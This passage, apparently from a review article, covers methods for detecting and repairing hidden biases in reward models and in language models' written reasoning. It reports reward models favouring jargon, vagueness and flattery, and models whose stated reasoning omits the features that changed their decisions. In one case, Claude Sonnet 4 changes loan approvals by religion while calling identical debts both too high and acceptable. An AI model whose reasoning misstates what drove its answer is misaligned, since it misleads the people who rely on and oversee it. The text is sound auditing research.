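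On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. A strong preference for a feature could match people's own preference. The models chose the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The models had no strong preference for jargon, but they still chose the response with more of it in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people.

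The training data only partly explains the models' tolerance for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when just one response contained jargon, people preferred it 54.4% of the time, which is a weak association. Some of the tolerance may come from earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar case for values. A search of the preference data would miss any bias that came from earlier training.

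Bharadwaj and colleagues repair the reward model by augmenting its training data. They take training pairs in which neither response has the feature, have GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and leave the preferred response and the preference label unchanged. They add 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, in some cases with extra examples from real conversations, and continue training the model. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

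| Feature | How often the models choose it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and the models' scores on RewardBench, an earlier general benchmark, hardly changed. Vagueness and jargon account for all of the improvement. (The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing list structure should be. If that isn't a printing error, the structure results mean little.)

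The design of the pairs may explain why the repair went too far for structure and sycophancy. SPIRE is designed to make a feature uninformative, but these pairs always add the feature to the losing response, which teaches the model that the feature is bad. Adding the feature to the preferred response equally often would avoid this, and would also stop GPT-4o's style from becoming a sign of a bad response.

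Even the improvement on jargon is limited, because there is little sign that the repaired models choose jargon in the same cases as people. They chose it in about 22% of pairs, almost the same rate as people. Choosing jargon at random at that rate would differ from people's choices in about 34% of pairs, and the repaired models' choices differed in roughly a third or more. Always choosing the plainer response would differ in only 21%.

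Newer work also repairs reward models without new training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five strong reward models. They adjust the model's internal numbers, much as SPIRE-R does, and report that this reduces the simpler biases without making the scores worse overall. This kind of correction did not work well on other biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the last layer and selects which features to correct for each new dataset, but only from a predefined list.

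### Whether written reasoning reveals what sways a model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a kind of explanation and is far easier to read than a saliency map, but it may leave out a feature that changed the answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such omissions when seven models from 2025 made decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions.

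A language model reads 30 of the task's inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposes candidate features. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each feature, which the pipeline uses to make two versions of many inputs. Another model rejects features whose edits change too much else in the input, which removed 42% of the candidates. The target model then makes a decision for each version and gives its reasoning.

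The statistical test, McNemar's, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If $D^+$ pairs changed in favour of the feature and $D^-$ against it, then

$$z = \frac{D^+ - D^-}{\sqrt{D^+ + D^-}}$$

is unlikely to be far from zero unless the feature matters. The threshold includes a Bonferroni correction. The pipeline reports a feature as an unstated bias if it passes and if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the responses from the changed pairs.

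Claude Sonnet 4 was given pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The published p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many decisions therefore changed for other reasons, so a single change is weak evidence that religion had an effect. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses from these pairs. In the example printed by Arcuschin and colleagues, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version and acceptable in the other, though the figures were identical.

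Every model had at least one unstated bias. The effects were mostly between two and six points, and those for gender and ethnicity favoured women and minority applicants. The pipeline also found features that earlier studies had not tested, such as formal writing and English proficiency in loan applications. Arcuschin and colleagues let the user decide whether such features are legitimate, and they warn that changing a name may introduce other associations.

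Two checks support the method. The pipeline detected 85% of the biases introduced by secretly instructing a model to favour certain features. It also correctly flagged none of the biases that the model was instructed to state openly. The weakest part of the pipeline is the language model that decides whether the reasoning cites a feature. It agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 samples.

The definition of "cites" also makes the reasoning look more informative than it is, because a statement that a feature is irrelevant counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background did change the decision, the reasoning was false, but the pipeline would not report a bias.

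Written reasoning can therefore suggest features to test, but its failure to mention a feature is poor evidence that the feature had no effect. The study provides less evidence about the opposite error, in which the reasoning mentions a feature that made no difference, because the pipeline drops frequently mentioned features without testing whether they change the decision.

### What is harder than in classification

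When GPT-4o edits a pair of sentences from MNLI, someone can check whether the label is still correct. A response to a prompt has no such label. An extra 100 words may be padding or useful detail, and replacing jargon with plain words may make an explanation clearer or less exact. A change in the score may therefore correctly reflect a change in quality.

Human judgement is the obvious standard, but it is noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on about 57% of the pairs for vagueness but only 16% of those for length. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time, although these people could also call a pair a tie, which makes full agreement less likely. Some of the reward models' disagreement with the majority must come from this noise.

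A language model judge is more consistent but may share the reward model's biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three language models chose the more sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Wang and colleagues' method finds only features on which the judge and the reward model disagree, so it would miss a bias toward flattery that both share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids this by keeping a candidate only if the reward model disagreed with a human preference and the candidate passed a counterfactual test.

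Open-ended output has no yes-or-no answer to count, so Arcuschin and colleagues suggest using any relevant measurement instead, such as a toxicity score or the number of times a response mentions something. The choice of measurement matters because a bias may appear in one kind of output and not in another. Arcuschin and colleagues found no significant demographic bias in decisions made by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, although an earlier study had found such biases in debates and career advice.
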